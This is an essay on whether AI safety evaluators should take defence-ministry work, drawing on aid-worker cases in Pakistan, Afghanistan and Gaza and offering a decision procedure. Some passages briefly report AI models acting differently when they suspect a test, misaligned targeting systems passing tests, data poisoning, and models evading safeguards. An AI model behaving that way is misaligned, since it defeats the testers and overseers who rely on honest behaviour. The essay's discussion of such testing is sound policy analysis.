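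Two other explanations, fewer vaccination drives and fear of the Taliban, fit the data less well. Health authorities did not cut back drives in the districts with high Islamist support, and the result stayed the same when the economists accounted for how much fighting each district had seen. Parents in the high-support districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a doctor and more likely to use healers outside formal medicine.

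The consequences included more polio. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, enough to roughly double the average, although the data cover only four separate years. The fall in vaccination was smaller among children born after mid-2012, by which time vaccinators had begun carrying religious texts and videos that described vaccines as compatible with Islam. The economists think this may explain the recovery but have not shown that it does.

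### Killings of polio workers, and an American promise

A campaign of violence against vaccinators began in July 2012, a year after the disclosure. It killed 70 health workers, according to the 2021 working paper. In Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border, health officials counted 112 deaths among polio workers and their guards between 2012 and late 2024, according to Dawn's *Attacks on vaccinators, their police guards claim 20 deaths in KP*. Of the 20 people killed there in 2024, 16 were police guards and three were polio workers.

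The attacks have continued. ABC News' *Suspected militants kill 2 police officers guarding polio workers in Pakistan* (2026) reports that gunmen on a motorcycle killed two officers on their way to protect vaccinators on 3 November 2026. The day before, militants had abducted four polio workers in another district. The vaccination programme has still made progress. By December 2025, Pakistan had reported 30 polio cases that year, down from 74 in the same period of 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Suspected militants kill 2 including a police officer guarding polio team* (2025).

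Nobody has linked the killings to the ruse as carefully as Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann linked the fall in vaccination to the events after July 2011. The CIA disputes that the ruse led to the killings. In emails from May 2014 that were later released, a CIA spokesperson told *The New York Times* that militants had been attacking aid workers in Pakistan for years before the raid on bin Laden's compound. That may well be true of aid workers in general, but the officials who spoke to Dawn date the attacks on polio teams in their province to 2012, and the June 2012 edict cited Afridi's case in calling such teams spies. The ruse probably gave militants a better excuse for violence that some of them already favoured.

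The deans of twelve American public health schools protested to President Obama in January 2013. That August the CIA's director, John Brennan, ordered the agency not to use vaccination programmes or their workers in its operations, and not to seek or exploit genetic material obtained through them. The policy applies worldwide. According to Newswise's *White House responds to public health deans* (2014), the White House told the deans about it in a letter dated 16 May 2014, almost three years after the disclosure.

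The CIA's promise covers vaccination but not other medical or aid work. It is agency policy rather than law, so a later director could presumably change it. Parents in Pakistan have no way to check whether the CIA is keeping it.

### Soldiers doing aid work in Afghanistan

Unlike the spy agency that pretended to run a health programme in Pakistan, armed forces in Afghanistan openly did work that looked like that of aid agencies. The United States and its allies set up provincial reconstruction teams, units of 100 to 250 troops with some civilian staff, which repaired schools, trained health workers and police, and supported local government. The first began in Gardez in November 2002. At the peak, 14 countries led a total of 26 teams, including 12 led by the United States, according to *Blurred Lines?* (Mitchell 2015).

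The teams were part of the campaign against the Taliban insurgency, and their projects were meant to win support for the Afghan government. The Globalist's *Why aid workers are targets* points out that the American counterinsurgency manual of 2006 listed humanitarian aid workers among the possible participants in such a campaign. The UN's non-binding guidelines for conflicts discourage soldiers from handing out aid themselves.

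Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), which had worked in Afghanistan for 24 years, accused the coalition of making aid workers and soldiers hard to tell apart. According to its *Transcript of Press Conference held in Kabul, Afghanistan on July 28, 2004* (2004), armed men in civilian clothes had driven white cars, provided health care and entered MSF's clinics. In May 2004 MSF complained about leaflets the coalition had distributed in the south. They showed an Afghan girl carrying a bag of wheat and told people to pass on information about the Taliban and al-Qaeda if they wanted aid to continue. The coalition apologised and promised to stop, as it had after earlier complaints.

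On 2 June 2004 attackers ambushed a clearly marked MSF car in Badghis province and killed five staff members, three Europeans and two Afghans. On 28 July MSF announced it was closing all its medical programmes in Afghanistan. It had been working in 13 provinces with about 80 international staff and 1,400 Afghans, treating tuberculosis and trying to reduce deaths in childbirth. It handed the programmes over to the health ministry and other organisations.

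Kenny Gluck, MSF's director of operations, gave two main reasons for leaving after the killings. The government had failed to arrest the killers, although investigators said they had identified them, and an alleged Taliban spokesman had threatened further attacks. Gluck said MSF had not been planning to leave before the killings, even though it had been complaining about the coalition's conduct for three years. His account was more careful than the common claim that this case proves military aid projects get aid workers killed. Mitchell, for example, writes that MSF blamed the reconstruction teams for contributing to the murders, and quotes a Taliban spokesman who said the victims had worked for the Americans.

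Investigators also told MSF that they did not believe the Taliban were involved. They suspected militias with legal status. MSF did not know whether the killers had been looking for MSF or for any aid workers, so the murders may have had little to do with the leaflets or the reconstruction teams. But the Taliban's claim that MSF worked for the Americans was easier to believe because American officials had talked as if aid agencies were on their side. In 2001 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, called aid agencies "force multipliers", a military term for anything that makes a force more effective.

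MSF refused to serve any side but still lost the ability to work in Afghanistan. An organisation's reputation for neutrality therefore depends partly on what soldiers, officials and other agencies do, which the organisation may not be able to prevent.

### Does military contact lead to more attacks?

If blurred roles endanger aid workers, attacks on them should be more common where soldiers do aid work. The early studies of Afghanistan could not settle this. In one, described by Mitchell, Clinton Watts of the US Military Academy at West Point found no significant link in 2003 and early 2004 between American troops in a province and incidents involving aid workers, but few reconstruction teams existed then. In a 2004 report, Save the Children thought the teams helped aid workers when they provided security and harmed them when they provided relief, but conceded that its anecdotal evidence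 could not support general conclusions.

Mitchell's study compared all 34 of Afghanistan's provinces in 2010 and 2011. The average province had between four and five incidents a year, counting killings, injuries, abductions and other crimes against aid workers. After accounting for differences such as a border with Pakistan, spending by aid organisations and opium farming, Mitchell found about three more incidents a year in provinces with a reconstruction team.

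When Mitchell separated the teams by lead country, provinces with teams led by countries other than the United States had 2.8 more incidents. Provinces with American-led teams had 1.7 more, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true number could be zero. Mitchell concludes that the blurred-lines explanation does not hold in general, because it should apply to American teams too. The estimates do not support that conclusion. The true number for American-led teams could also be 2.8, so the study does not show that they were safer. It also does not show that the other teams caused the extra incidents, because commanders may have sent teams to provinces that were already dangerous in ways the data did not capture.

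A wider study, *Conflict, Peacekeeping and Humanitarian Security* (Hoelscher, Miklian and Nygård, 2017), examined attacks on aid workers around the world from 1997 to 2014. Attacks increased with the presence and severity of armed conflict, but having an international military force in the country did not seem to raise or lower the risk. Because the study compares whole countries, it could miss a local effect, for instance in a town where soldiers and aid workers both run clinics. It is still good evidence against the claim that foreign troops generally make aid work more dangerous.

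Some researchers doubt that attackers mistake aid workers for soldiers. In *A strategic logic of attacking aid workers*, Narang and Stanton argue that much of the violence against aid workers in Afghanistan was strategic. According to UC Santa Barbara, where Narang teaches, the aim was to push aid workers out of particular regions. If so, attackers knew whom they were attacking, and a clearer distinction between soldiers and aid workers would have protected few people.

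Counts of attacks also leave out an important cost, which is that agencies leave areas that become too dangerous. Attackers then have fewer aid workers to attack. Sauter's *A Shrinking Humanitarian Space* starts from a puzzle in Mali, where the UN peacekeeping mission was the deadliest in the world but aid workers were not a prominent target. Sauter argues that the peacekeepers' own aid-like projects made areas less secure and reduced the space in which aid workers could operate. A low number of attacks can therefore mean either that aid workers are safe or that they have left. MSF's departure from Afghanistan would have tended to lower the number of attacks there in later years.

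The evidence that military involvement endangers aid workers is weak, and the severity of the war affects their safety more. The evidence that people can lose services is stronger, because patients in 13 Afghan provinces lost MSF's care after the killings, whatever the motive was.

### Food aid under military control in Gaza

In both earlier cases, ordinary aid programmes continued under civilian control. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, backed by the United States and Israel, replaced part of the civilian system. It began handing out food in late May 2025, after Israel had blocked aid to Gaza for about eleven weeks. The UN and its partners had used some 400 distribution points, but the foundation opened four, most in the far south. Armed American contractors guarded the sites, and Israeli troops controlled the land around them. Israel and the foundation argued that this system would keep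 food away from Hamas.

UN agencies refused to join. Tom Fletcher, the UN's humanitarian chief, told the Security Council in May 2025 that the plan would make aid depend on political and military aims, force more people from their homes and exclude those who could not travel to the sites. The plan also went against UN rules on civilian control and on using a warring party's forces. Jake Wood, the foundation's executive director, resigned just before distribution began because he did not think the plan could respect the four humanitarian principles.

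The UN Human Rights Office recorded at least 1,760 Palestinians killed while seeking aid between 27 May and 13 August 2025, 994 of them near the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation's sites and 766 along the routes of supply convoys. The office attributed most of the killings to the Israeli military. The health ministry in Gaza's Hamas-run administration reported higher totals. The Israeli military said its soldiers had fired warning shots at people who approached them, and the foundation rejected the UN's figures. When the foundation closed in November 2025, it said it had provided more than 180 million meals.

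These figures cannot show how many people would have died under a different system, since hundreds were killed near convoys that the foundation did not run. But the design of its sites put people at risk, because hungry people had to walk through areas held by one side's army to get food and could not choose a safer distribution point closer to home.

### Deception, association and control

Aid workers lost trust or safety for a different reason in each of these places. In Pakistan, the CIA used a health programme for a hidden purpose. In Afghanistan, soldiers and officials openly treated aid as part of the war effort. In Gaza, one party to the war controlled where people could get aid and who guarded it.

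The evidence of lost trust is strongest in cases of deception. Parents stopped vaccinating their children against polio and measles, even though the CIA had used a different vaccine, and they turned away health workers who had no part in the CIA's operation. An honest organisation can do little to prevent this. Afridi's own staff didn't know whom they were working for, and the agency's later promise not to do it again is hard to verify.

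Visible association is more common, but the studies of attacks suggest that the harm it does varies widely and may be small. People who see an aid worker talking to an officer may draw the wrong conclusion, and the organisation can try to correct it by explaining what it does and keeping its staff and vehicles distinct from the military's. This works less well when someone has an interest in spreading the wrong conclusion, as the Taliban did.

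When a warring party controls an aid programme, explaining the programme to people does not help, because those who think the warring party runs it are right. Only a change in who made the decisions would have solved this problem at the foundation's sites. Even if the UN had sent its own staff there and put its logo on the food, Israeli forces would still have decided who could reach the sites.

### What transfers to AI safety work

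All three can happen in AI testing. An evaluator might tell a foreign company that it is testing a model for safety while also noting weaknesses that the evaluator's own government could exploit. That would be deception, and the tester running the session might not know about it. An evaluator that openly tests a ministry's AI agent accepts being visibly associated with that ministry. If the ministry also chooses the tests and decides who may see the results, it controls the evaluation, even if an independent organisation's name is on the report.

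Loss of access is the harm most likely to carry over from aid organisations to AI safety researchers. Evaluators often depend on developers to let them test unreleased models voluntarily, much as vaccinators depend on parents to let them in. If a developer learns that one evaluator has passed secrets to a military, it has good reason to be wary of the others, especially those from the same country. Pakistani parents became wary of health workers in general for a similar reason. A law requiring developers to admit testers would reduce the risk of losing access, but a developer that distrusts its testers could still share as little as the law allows.

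People may also disbelieve the findings of AI safety researchers who work with militaries. The vaccines in Pakistan worked as well after July 2011 as before, but fewer parents had their children vaccinated. Similarly, a correct warning about an AI system is of little use if the people who run the system think the warning serves a foreign army. The Pakistani results suggest that trust would fall most among people who were already suspicious, and would fall further if someone had a reason to encourage their suspicion. A company with a poor test result, or a government that dislikes a finding, could point to the evaluator's defence contract instead of answering the evidence.

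An AI test is often easier for outsiders to check than a vaccine. Parents can't easily tell from their own child whether a vaccine works, because most unvaccinated children stay healthy while enough others are protected, whereas other researchers can often repeat an AI test if they have the method and the model. An evaluator that publishes its methods and tests widely available models therefore has some protection against distrust. It has much less when it tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, because outsiders must take its word for the result.

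AI safety researchers mostly do not face the physical danger that aid workers do. Evaluators usually work at computers far from any fighting, and their reports can be delivered without anyone crossing a front line. Staff who visit a force at war to see how it uses a system are one exception. Research partners abroad could also face legal danger if their government treats contact with a foreign military's contractor as spying. In Pakistan, the local doctor was sentenced to 33 years in prison, while the Americans who had recruited him were not imprisoned.

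The percentages from Pakistan cannot be used to estimate how many partners the hypothetical evaluator would lose by accepting the ministry's $1.5 million, because they measure the effect of a secret operation and a hostile propaganda campaign. The ministry, however, is proposing an open contract. If the evaluator discloses it, its partners in five countries may object, but they will know what they are objecting to. The evaluator would risk far more if ministry staff used the project to learn about the two AI companies' unreleased models and the companies found out from a newspaper.

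## Deciding whether to help at all

Some researchers think AI safety organisations should always refuse offers from defence ministries. Others think refusing makes deadly failures more likely. Much of the disagreement depends on facts about the particular offer, which an organisation can check before it replies.

### The case for helping

Armed forces already rely on AI in combat. When the United States attacked Iran in 2026, its commanders used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's targeting software, to produce and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. In May the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose models may run on its most secret networks from one to eight,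 but it did not add testing staff or facilities to match. Senators from both parties were still worried about this gap in October, when they proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

Faulty military software has killed people. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. *Off Target* (2026), a paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu for the Washington think tank CNAS, uses these cases to argue that AI will be harder to check than ordinary software. Engineers can trace the rules in ordinary software, but a neural network learns from data, and nobody can read its rules in the code.

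The three researchers worry most about misalignment, where a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong thing will find more wrong targets as it becomes more capable. It may also pass its tests, because the wrong goal can produce the right behaviour until conditions change. The researchers want defence bodies to support several independent evaluators, since developers have a conflict of interest and any single tester will miss something.

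Researchers can test commercial models without a defence contract, and outside testers have already found weaknesses in them. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) put 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation to 21 models, and found critical gaps that ordinary safety tests do not look for. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that Vals AI found commercial models' limits on military targeting were weak. Researchers need a ministry's cooperation only to test the systems it has built around those models.

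Supporters of military work also argue that less careful people will do it if careful people refuse. In early 2026 the company AE Studio invited alignment researchers to join short projects funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. When a reader objected in the discussion under *AICRAFT DARPA funded AI alignment researchers applications*, someone replied that the Pentagon would build AI systems anyway, and that the systems would be less safe if alignment researchers stayed away.

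Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, is a more reluctant supporter. In a personal post, *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Barak writes that he would prefer AI companies to work on science, health care and education before anything related to weapons or spying, and another company to do the military work. But since OpenAI had signed a defence contract, Barak wanted it to test its models very extensively before anyone used them to help select targets.

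In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), the evaluator Apollo Research offers American defence and intelligence agencies a plan for testing whether models are reliable and governable. Matteo Pistillo, a senior researcher at Apollo, works on evaluations to ensure that advanced systems meet national security standards, according to his Lawfare page.

Helping can also mean working to limit weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to work with military leaders and diplomats on agreements between rival states. Nuclear inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Nobody has a comparable method for AI, and inventing one would help both sides of an agreement. Researchers who do this work should lose less trust abroad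 than those who improve one country's systems.

Some of these people have a stake in the answer. Fujimoto and Benz work at an American government laboratory, and Apollo's business is testing models. In *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) called for DARPA-style funding of neglected alignment research about a year before Rosenblatt's company, AE Studio, advertised its DARPA project. Rosenblatt mainly argues that alignment research often makes models perform better. If so, an opponent of military work could reply that a safety researcher who helps an army also makes its systems more powerful.

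### The case for refusing

The most detailed criticism comes from Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) at the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry critically. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI safety tests can weaken the safety engineering that armed forces already have.

Safety engineers start from a decision about how much harm society will accept from a particular system in a particular use. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then have to show that the system stays within the limit. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Levels, sets how often a system may fail when someone needs it:

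| Level | Permitted failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies and safety organisations have kept this discipline's terms but dropped much of its content. A "safety case", for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one environment. AI companies apply the term to claims like a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without defining such a catastrophe or giving an acceptable probability. "Red-teaming" used to mean staging a realistic attack to test whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI it usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful. General tests of a model's abilities have a similar flaw, because good scores on puzzles are weak evidence of how it will perform in command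 and control. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify particular designs against particular requirements, not "vehicles" in general.

An officer responsible for managing risk may see familiar words, assume that the system meets the familiar standard and approve it. Khlaaf and Myers West call this a "veneer of safety". They also object that it lets technologists decide how many deaths are acceptable, a decision that belongs to elected representatives and the public. Since civilian standards often follow military ones, lower military standards could spread to power grids and policing.

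An evaluator might report that an agent got 95% of its test questions right, but a 5% failure rate meets only level 1. To reach level 3, the agent could fail at most once in 1,000 uses. To be 95% confident of that, a tester would need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, in conditions like those of real use.

Khlaaf and Myers West rely mainly on the wording of AI companies' safety frameworks and on the methods governments have chosen. They point to Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to design an evaluation framework for AI models. The task force tested general capabilities instead of following established military practice, and ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation. They criticise Britain's AI Security Institute for a similar approach. These examples show that weak tests have entered defence work. That is a good reason to worry about false approvals, but the examples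 don't show how often they happen.

The second objection is about researchers' own safety. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that universities, companies and even individual researchers could become lawful targets in war if their work is turned into AI weapons. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can lose its protection if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Nobody has settled how this rule applies to AI models, training data or computing centres that serve both civilians and soldiers.

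Buildings and computers are more likely than people to become lawful targets. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a researcher who published a test method years ago is very unlikely to be a lawful target. Protocol I allows an attack on an object only if it would bring a definite military advantage. A computing centre that runs a targeting system during a war might meet that condition, and a civilian researcher could be inside it.

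Simmons-Edler and colleagues want institutions to declare publicly where their civilian research ends and their military work begins, disclose military funding, and keep staff, models, computers and money for the two kinds of work separate. Many institutions used to publish such declarations but have quietly dropped them, which has confused and worried their employees. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also think students and junior researchers should join classified projects only if they choose to, and that review boards like those that already check biological research could examine the military implications of AI projects.

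Others object to the purpose of the work. The strongly anti-war reader who criticised the DARPA project compared it to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. On this view, armies want aligned AI so that they can build more dangerous AI, and safety researchers should not help them. The AI Now Institute has called for a moratorium on military uses of AI until rigorous evidence shows that the systems are safe enough. It adds that company secrecy and military classification together keep independent experts from getting that evidence.

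### How each side answers the other

Supporters can accept most of what Khlaaf and Myers West say and still want to help. If existing tests are too vague, safety organisations can write better ones, with a stated use and a failure rate set in advance. Some safety engineers are trying to do this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in the alignment community's safety cases and works through an improved one for deceptive models and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

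Khlaaf does not oppose outside testing either. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute about the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies, Khlaaf called independent assessment an existing core requirement for military systems and criticised the department for halving its operational testing office. These remarks support the case for helping more strongly than a statement from AE Studio or Apollo would, because Khlaaf has no reason to flatter AI evaluators. On this view, though, outside tests must meet established military standards, because a test that falls below them may be worse than no test.

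Opponents can reply that better tests won't help if nobody outside the military sees the results. An agent may fail an evaluator's demanding test, and the ministry may classify the report and deploy the agent anyway. The ministry could then say truthfully that an independent organisation had tested it. Contract terms can reduce this risk, but an organisation that cannot get them should give the objection a lot of weight.

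The argument that someone else will do the work supports helping only when the replacement would be worse, because refusing does no harm if the replacement would be just as good. OpenAI signed its contract hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*), so a large supplier of models is evidently easy to replace. This is weak evidence about evaluators, because a military can run its systems without an outside test but not without a model.

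The reply to the anti-war reader accused people who refuse of caring more about "clean hands" than results. That accusation assumes only results matter, which many objectors deny. Someone who thinks a war is unjust may refuse to help fight it even if a less scrupulous person will do the work instead. Supporters of helping have a stronger argument when the work mainly protects people from the system, for instance by showing that it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. But the same finding will usually help the army fix the system and use it more.

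The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the risk to civilian researchers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom works at the US Army War College, want clear boundaries, but they also say that researchers who hope to shape policy must engage with armed forces. They suggest that outside experts help set international testing standards while governments use their own staff to test their weapons. That would keep civilian researchers away from classified systems, but it relies on governments to apply the standards honestly.

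### A procedure for deciding

An organisation can turn these arguments into five steps, and should take them before it discusses a fee.

1. Name the need. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) asks researchers to specify which military system they mean and what its benefits and risks are. "Making defence AI safer" is too vague to assess. "Finding out whether this agent invents sources when it has none" is specific enough, and the organisation can then ask who would get hurt if nobody found out.
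2. Ask who else could meet it well enough and in time, as the last-resort rule requires. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would add federally funded research centres as outside assessors of American AI evaluation standards. Some needs have few takers, because the problems have no immediate commercial payoff and companies neglect them, according to DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026).
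3. Ask whether the client is at war, likely to be at war before the work ends, or supplying a force that is. The answer should cover what the system could do as well as what the ministry plans for it, since Claude is a general-purpose model and still helped to choose targets in Iran.
4. List who might withdraw trust, by name. "Foreign researchers" is not a useful entry, but a particular university that shares data is. For each one, write down how likely it is to leave and what would stop if it did. Where confidentiality allows, ask them.
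5. Decide who decides. The manager who would run the project and spend the fee should not have the final say. A nonprofit can leave the decision to board members who gain nothing from the contract, with advice from a review board of the kind Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest. They should record their reasons, so that later staff can tell whether those reasons still hold.

### The invented evaluator's choice

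Suppose the ministry wants the invented evaluator to test an agent that drafts briefings for intelligence analysts, and that its country is at peace. The evaluator can compare the benefit of helping with the risk to its partnerships by estimating four numbers:

- V is the value of the work to the people it would protect. It does not include the fee.
- q is the chance that someone else would do the work equally well.
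- p is the chance that a partner leaves because of the contract.
- L is the loss if that partner leaves, in the same units as V.

If the evaluator refuses, the world still gets the work with probability q. Helping therefore adds only (1 − q)V, and it costs pL on average. It pays if

(1 − q)V > pL

The evaluator should refuse if p is greater than (1 − q)V / L. Suppose it scores the work at V = 10 and the loss of an important partner at L = 40, because it could no longer test that partner's unreleased models.

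| Chance that someone else would do it as well (q) | Break-even chance of losing the partner (p) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.75 | 6.25% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% |

Conscium already tests agents for made-up answers, so the evaluator might put q at 0.9 for that part of the job. It would then have to be at least 97.5% sure of keeping its partner to justify helping. It has partners in five countries, and some of their governments may distrust the ministry, so it can't be that sure and should decline.

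A narrower task could change the result. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. CNAS reports that on some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, while its predecessor did so less than 10% of the time. Far fewer testers know how to deal with this problem. If the evaluator offers to work only on this, and q falls to 0.5 while V stays at 10, it can accept a risk of up to 12.5%. Suppose it consults its partners and estimates p at 10%. Helping then has an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 4, so the evaluator should continue talking to the ministry. An estimate of 13% would have reversed the decision.

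If several partners might leave, their risks add up. With five partners worth 40 each and q at 0.5, the average risk per partner must stay below 2.5%.

The evaluator should also consider that Khlaaf and Myers West may be right about its own tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it wrongly approves a bad agent in its report, a harm valued at −20. The expected value of the work falls from 10 to 4, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. At q = 0.5 the break-even risk drops to 5%, and the evaluator should refuse after all. It could lower the chance of false approval by agreeing on a specific use and an acceptable failure rate before testing, which may matter more to the decision than reassuring its partners would.

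The numbers are guesses, so the sum is most useful for showing which guess matters most. It also leaves out several downsides, including the loss of other work the evaluator could do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want outsiders to test models during training instead of just before release, which would take even more staff time. Unless the evaluator can use the fee to hire more testers, it will have to take people off such projects.

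The sum also omits harm to other evaluators' reputations and to the people the force attacks using better intelligence. It treats a small chance of disaster like any other loss, but partners may all leave at once after one bad news story, and the evaluator might not survive even if its expected loss looked acceptable.

Moral objections do not fit into the sum, because someone who believes it is wrong to help an army fight an unjust war won't change their mind if V is 20 instead of 10. So the board should ask about such objections before anyone estimates a number. If the board members share an objection, they should refuse the work, however large the benefit looks. If only some of the staff object, the evaluator can still accept the work, but it should let them stay off the project without harming their careers.

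## Choosing how closely to work

An organisation that has decided to help can publish a test without any contact with the military, or it can send staff to work inside a ministry. The table lists the main arrangements, starting with the one furthest from military operations.

| Arrangement | What the military gets | What the organisation sees and controls | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
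| Publish tests that anyone can use | A method to run on its own systems, which its opponents get too | Controls the test, but sees no military system and has no say in how anyone uses the test | Nearly everything, by repeating the test |
| Advise legislators | New duties and standards, if the legislature adopts them | Controls its advice, but sees no military system | The advice, if it is public, and the text of the law |
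| Work through a civilian intermediary | Whatever methods or findings the intermediary passes on | Controls what it gives the intermediary, but not where that goes next | Whatever the intermediary publishes |
| Test under contract | An answer about its own system | Sees the system, with as much data and control as the contract grants | Whatever the contract lets the organisation publish |
| Place staff inside | Daily advice, under its own direction | Sees the most, but the defence body's managers set the tasks | Very little |

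The table ranks working relationships, but the task matters too. A researcher on loan to a ministry who teaches clerks to spot invented sources is further from the use of force than a contractor who tests a targeting system from home. An organisation should judge an offer by both the relationship and what the system does. Like an aid agency, it should work more closely only when a more distant arrangement cannot meet the need.

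### Published tests and advice to legislators

Researchers can do a lot without a ministry's permission. Johns, Jin and Zhang, for example, asked commercial models 519 questions about the law of war. When such questions are public, an army can use them for free and a sceptic can repeat the test.

Publishing tests has drawbacks, though. A developer can train a model on the public questions, which raises its score without making it safer. Researchers can prevent this by keeping some questions secret, but then outsiders can check less of the test. A published test also cannot reveal faults that appear only with a ministry's own documents and software. And researchers cannot stop an officer from treating a good score as approval for a use the test never covered, which is the danger Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

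Advice to legislators can reach further, because a law can oblige a defence ministry to test its systems. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) is an example. The evaluator published this short brief on 12 December 2025, after the House of Representatives had passed the annual US defence bill and before the Senate voted. It picked out seven provisions:

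- Two create the Defense Department's team for assessing AI models and its committee on future AI.
- One lets the department set up AI institutes at host institutions, with facilities for testing systems before deployment.
- Two require policies and standards to protect AI systems from threats such as tampering, data leaks and prompts that get round safeguards.
- Two concern intelligence. The NSA must look for vulnerabilities in advanced AI, and the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk.

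Apollo connected these provisions to misalignment. For example, an attacker who poisons a model's training data can give the model goals that its commanders never intended. Apollo wanted the department to expand its existing procedures with scheming evaluations, which test whether a model hides its real aims, and control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold even if the model works against them. Testers would compare the results with failure rates fixed in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West also want acceptable failure rates, although the brief does not propose any.

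Apollo did not need to see a military system to write the brief, and anyone can compare it with the law. But Apollo had a commercial interest, since several of the provisions create demand for the tests it runs. The brief is also weak evidence that Apollo influenced the law, because it came too late to shape the House text and Apollo itself connects the assessment team to the government's AI Action Plan. LawAI, a legal research group, lists the team's assessment framework and the committee among the most notable of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the final act, and says many of the others focus on speeding up adoption.

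Congress is still debating what AI companies must tell the military. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent reports that it would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more, and that the department would have 180 days to write the rules. Companies would have to describe their security practices, say who has access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and disclose cases where a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. They would have 72 hours to report a security incident such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

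A safety organisation that supports this bill could get more failures reported without testing anything itself. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, so outsiders probably couldn't read them. Some organisations may also dislike one of the bill's aims. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks linked similar language in the annual defence bill to concerns about Chinese nationals who work in American laboratories. An organisation with Chinese colleagues could support the reports on failures and oppose singling out staff by nationality, but it would need to say both publicly.

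In mid-October the bill was still a proposal. Similar rules might pass sooner as part of the defence bill for 2027. The House text would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The Senate committee's version includes provisions on oversight of military AI, according to Senator Gillibrand's office (*Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill*, 2026). By 15 October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only passed committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

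### CAISI and its military members

A civilian intermediary passes knowledge or findings between a safety organisation and a defence body. The American institute CAISI does this on a large scale. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release and do research with them.

Developers reduce the safeguards on many of the models they give CAISI so that testers can measure what the models are able to do. An ordinary model may refuse a request to help break into a computer, and the tester then learns little about what it could do. But a model without safeguards is also more useful to anyone who wants to attack computers, so it matters who takes part in the testing.

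Government testing of AI models can include the military. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part, and the testing agreements support work in classified environments. These evaluators regularly give feedback through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), the taskforce that CAISI chairs. Its founding members in November 2024 included the Defense Department's AI office, the NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than 10 agencies. NIST says members lend experts and equipment, develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments.

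A safety organisation that works with CAISI gets some distance from the military, because it deals with a civilian agency, can take civilian money and need not send anyone to a military building. But its findings may reach the NSA almost as quickly as if it had sent them there itself. In Yemen, OCHA anonymised the coordinates of aid sites, but NIST's announcements describe no similar filter between CAISI's tests and the taskforce's military members.

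Removing those members would make some tests worse. The NSA knows a lot about breaking into computers, and the national laboratories know about nuclear weapons, while CAISI has a budget of only $10 million a year. It would be better for military experts to help write the tests without handling the models or the raw results. If they must attend the tests, CAISI could list who was present and show the list to the developer and any outside organisation that contributed.

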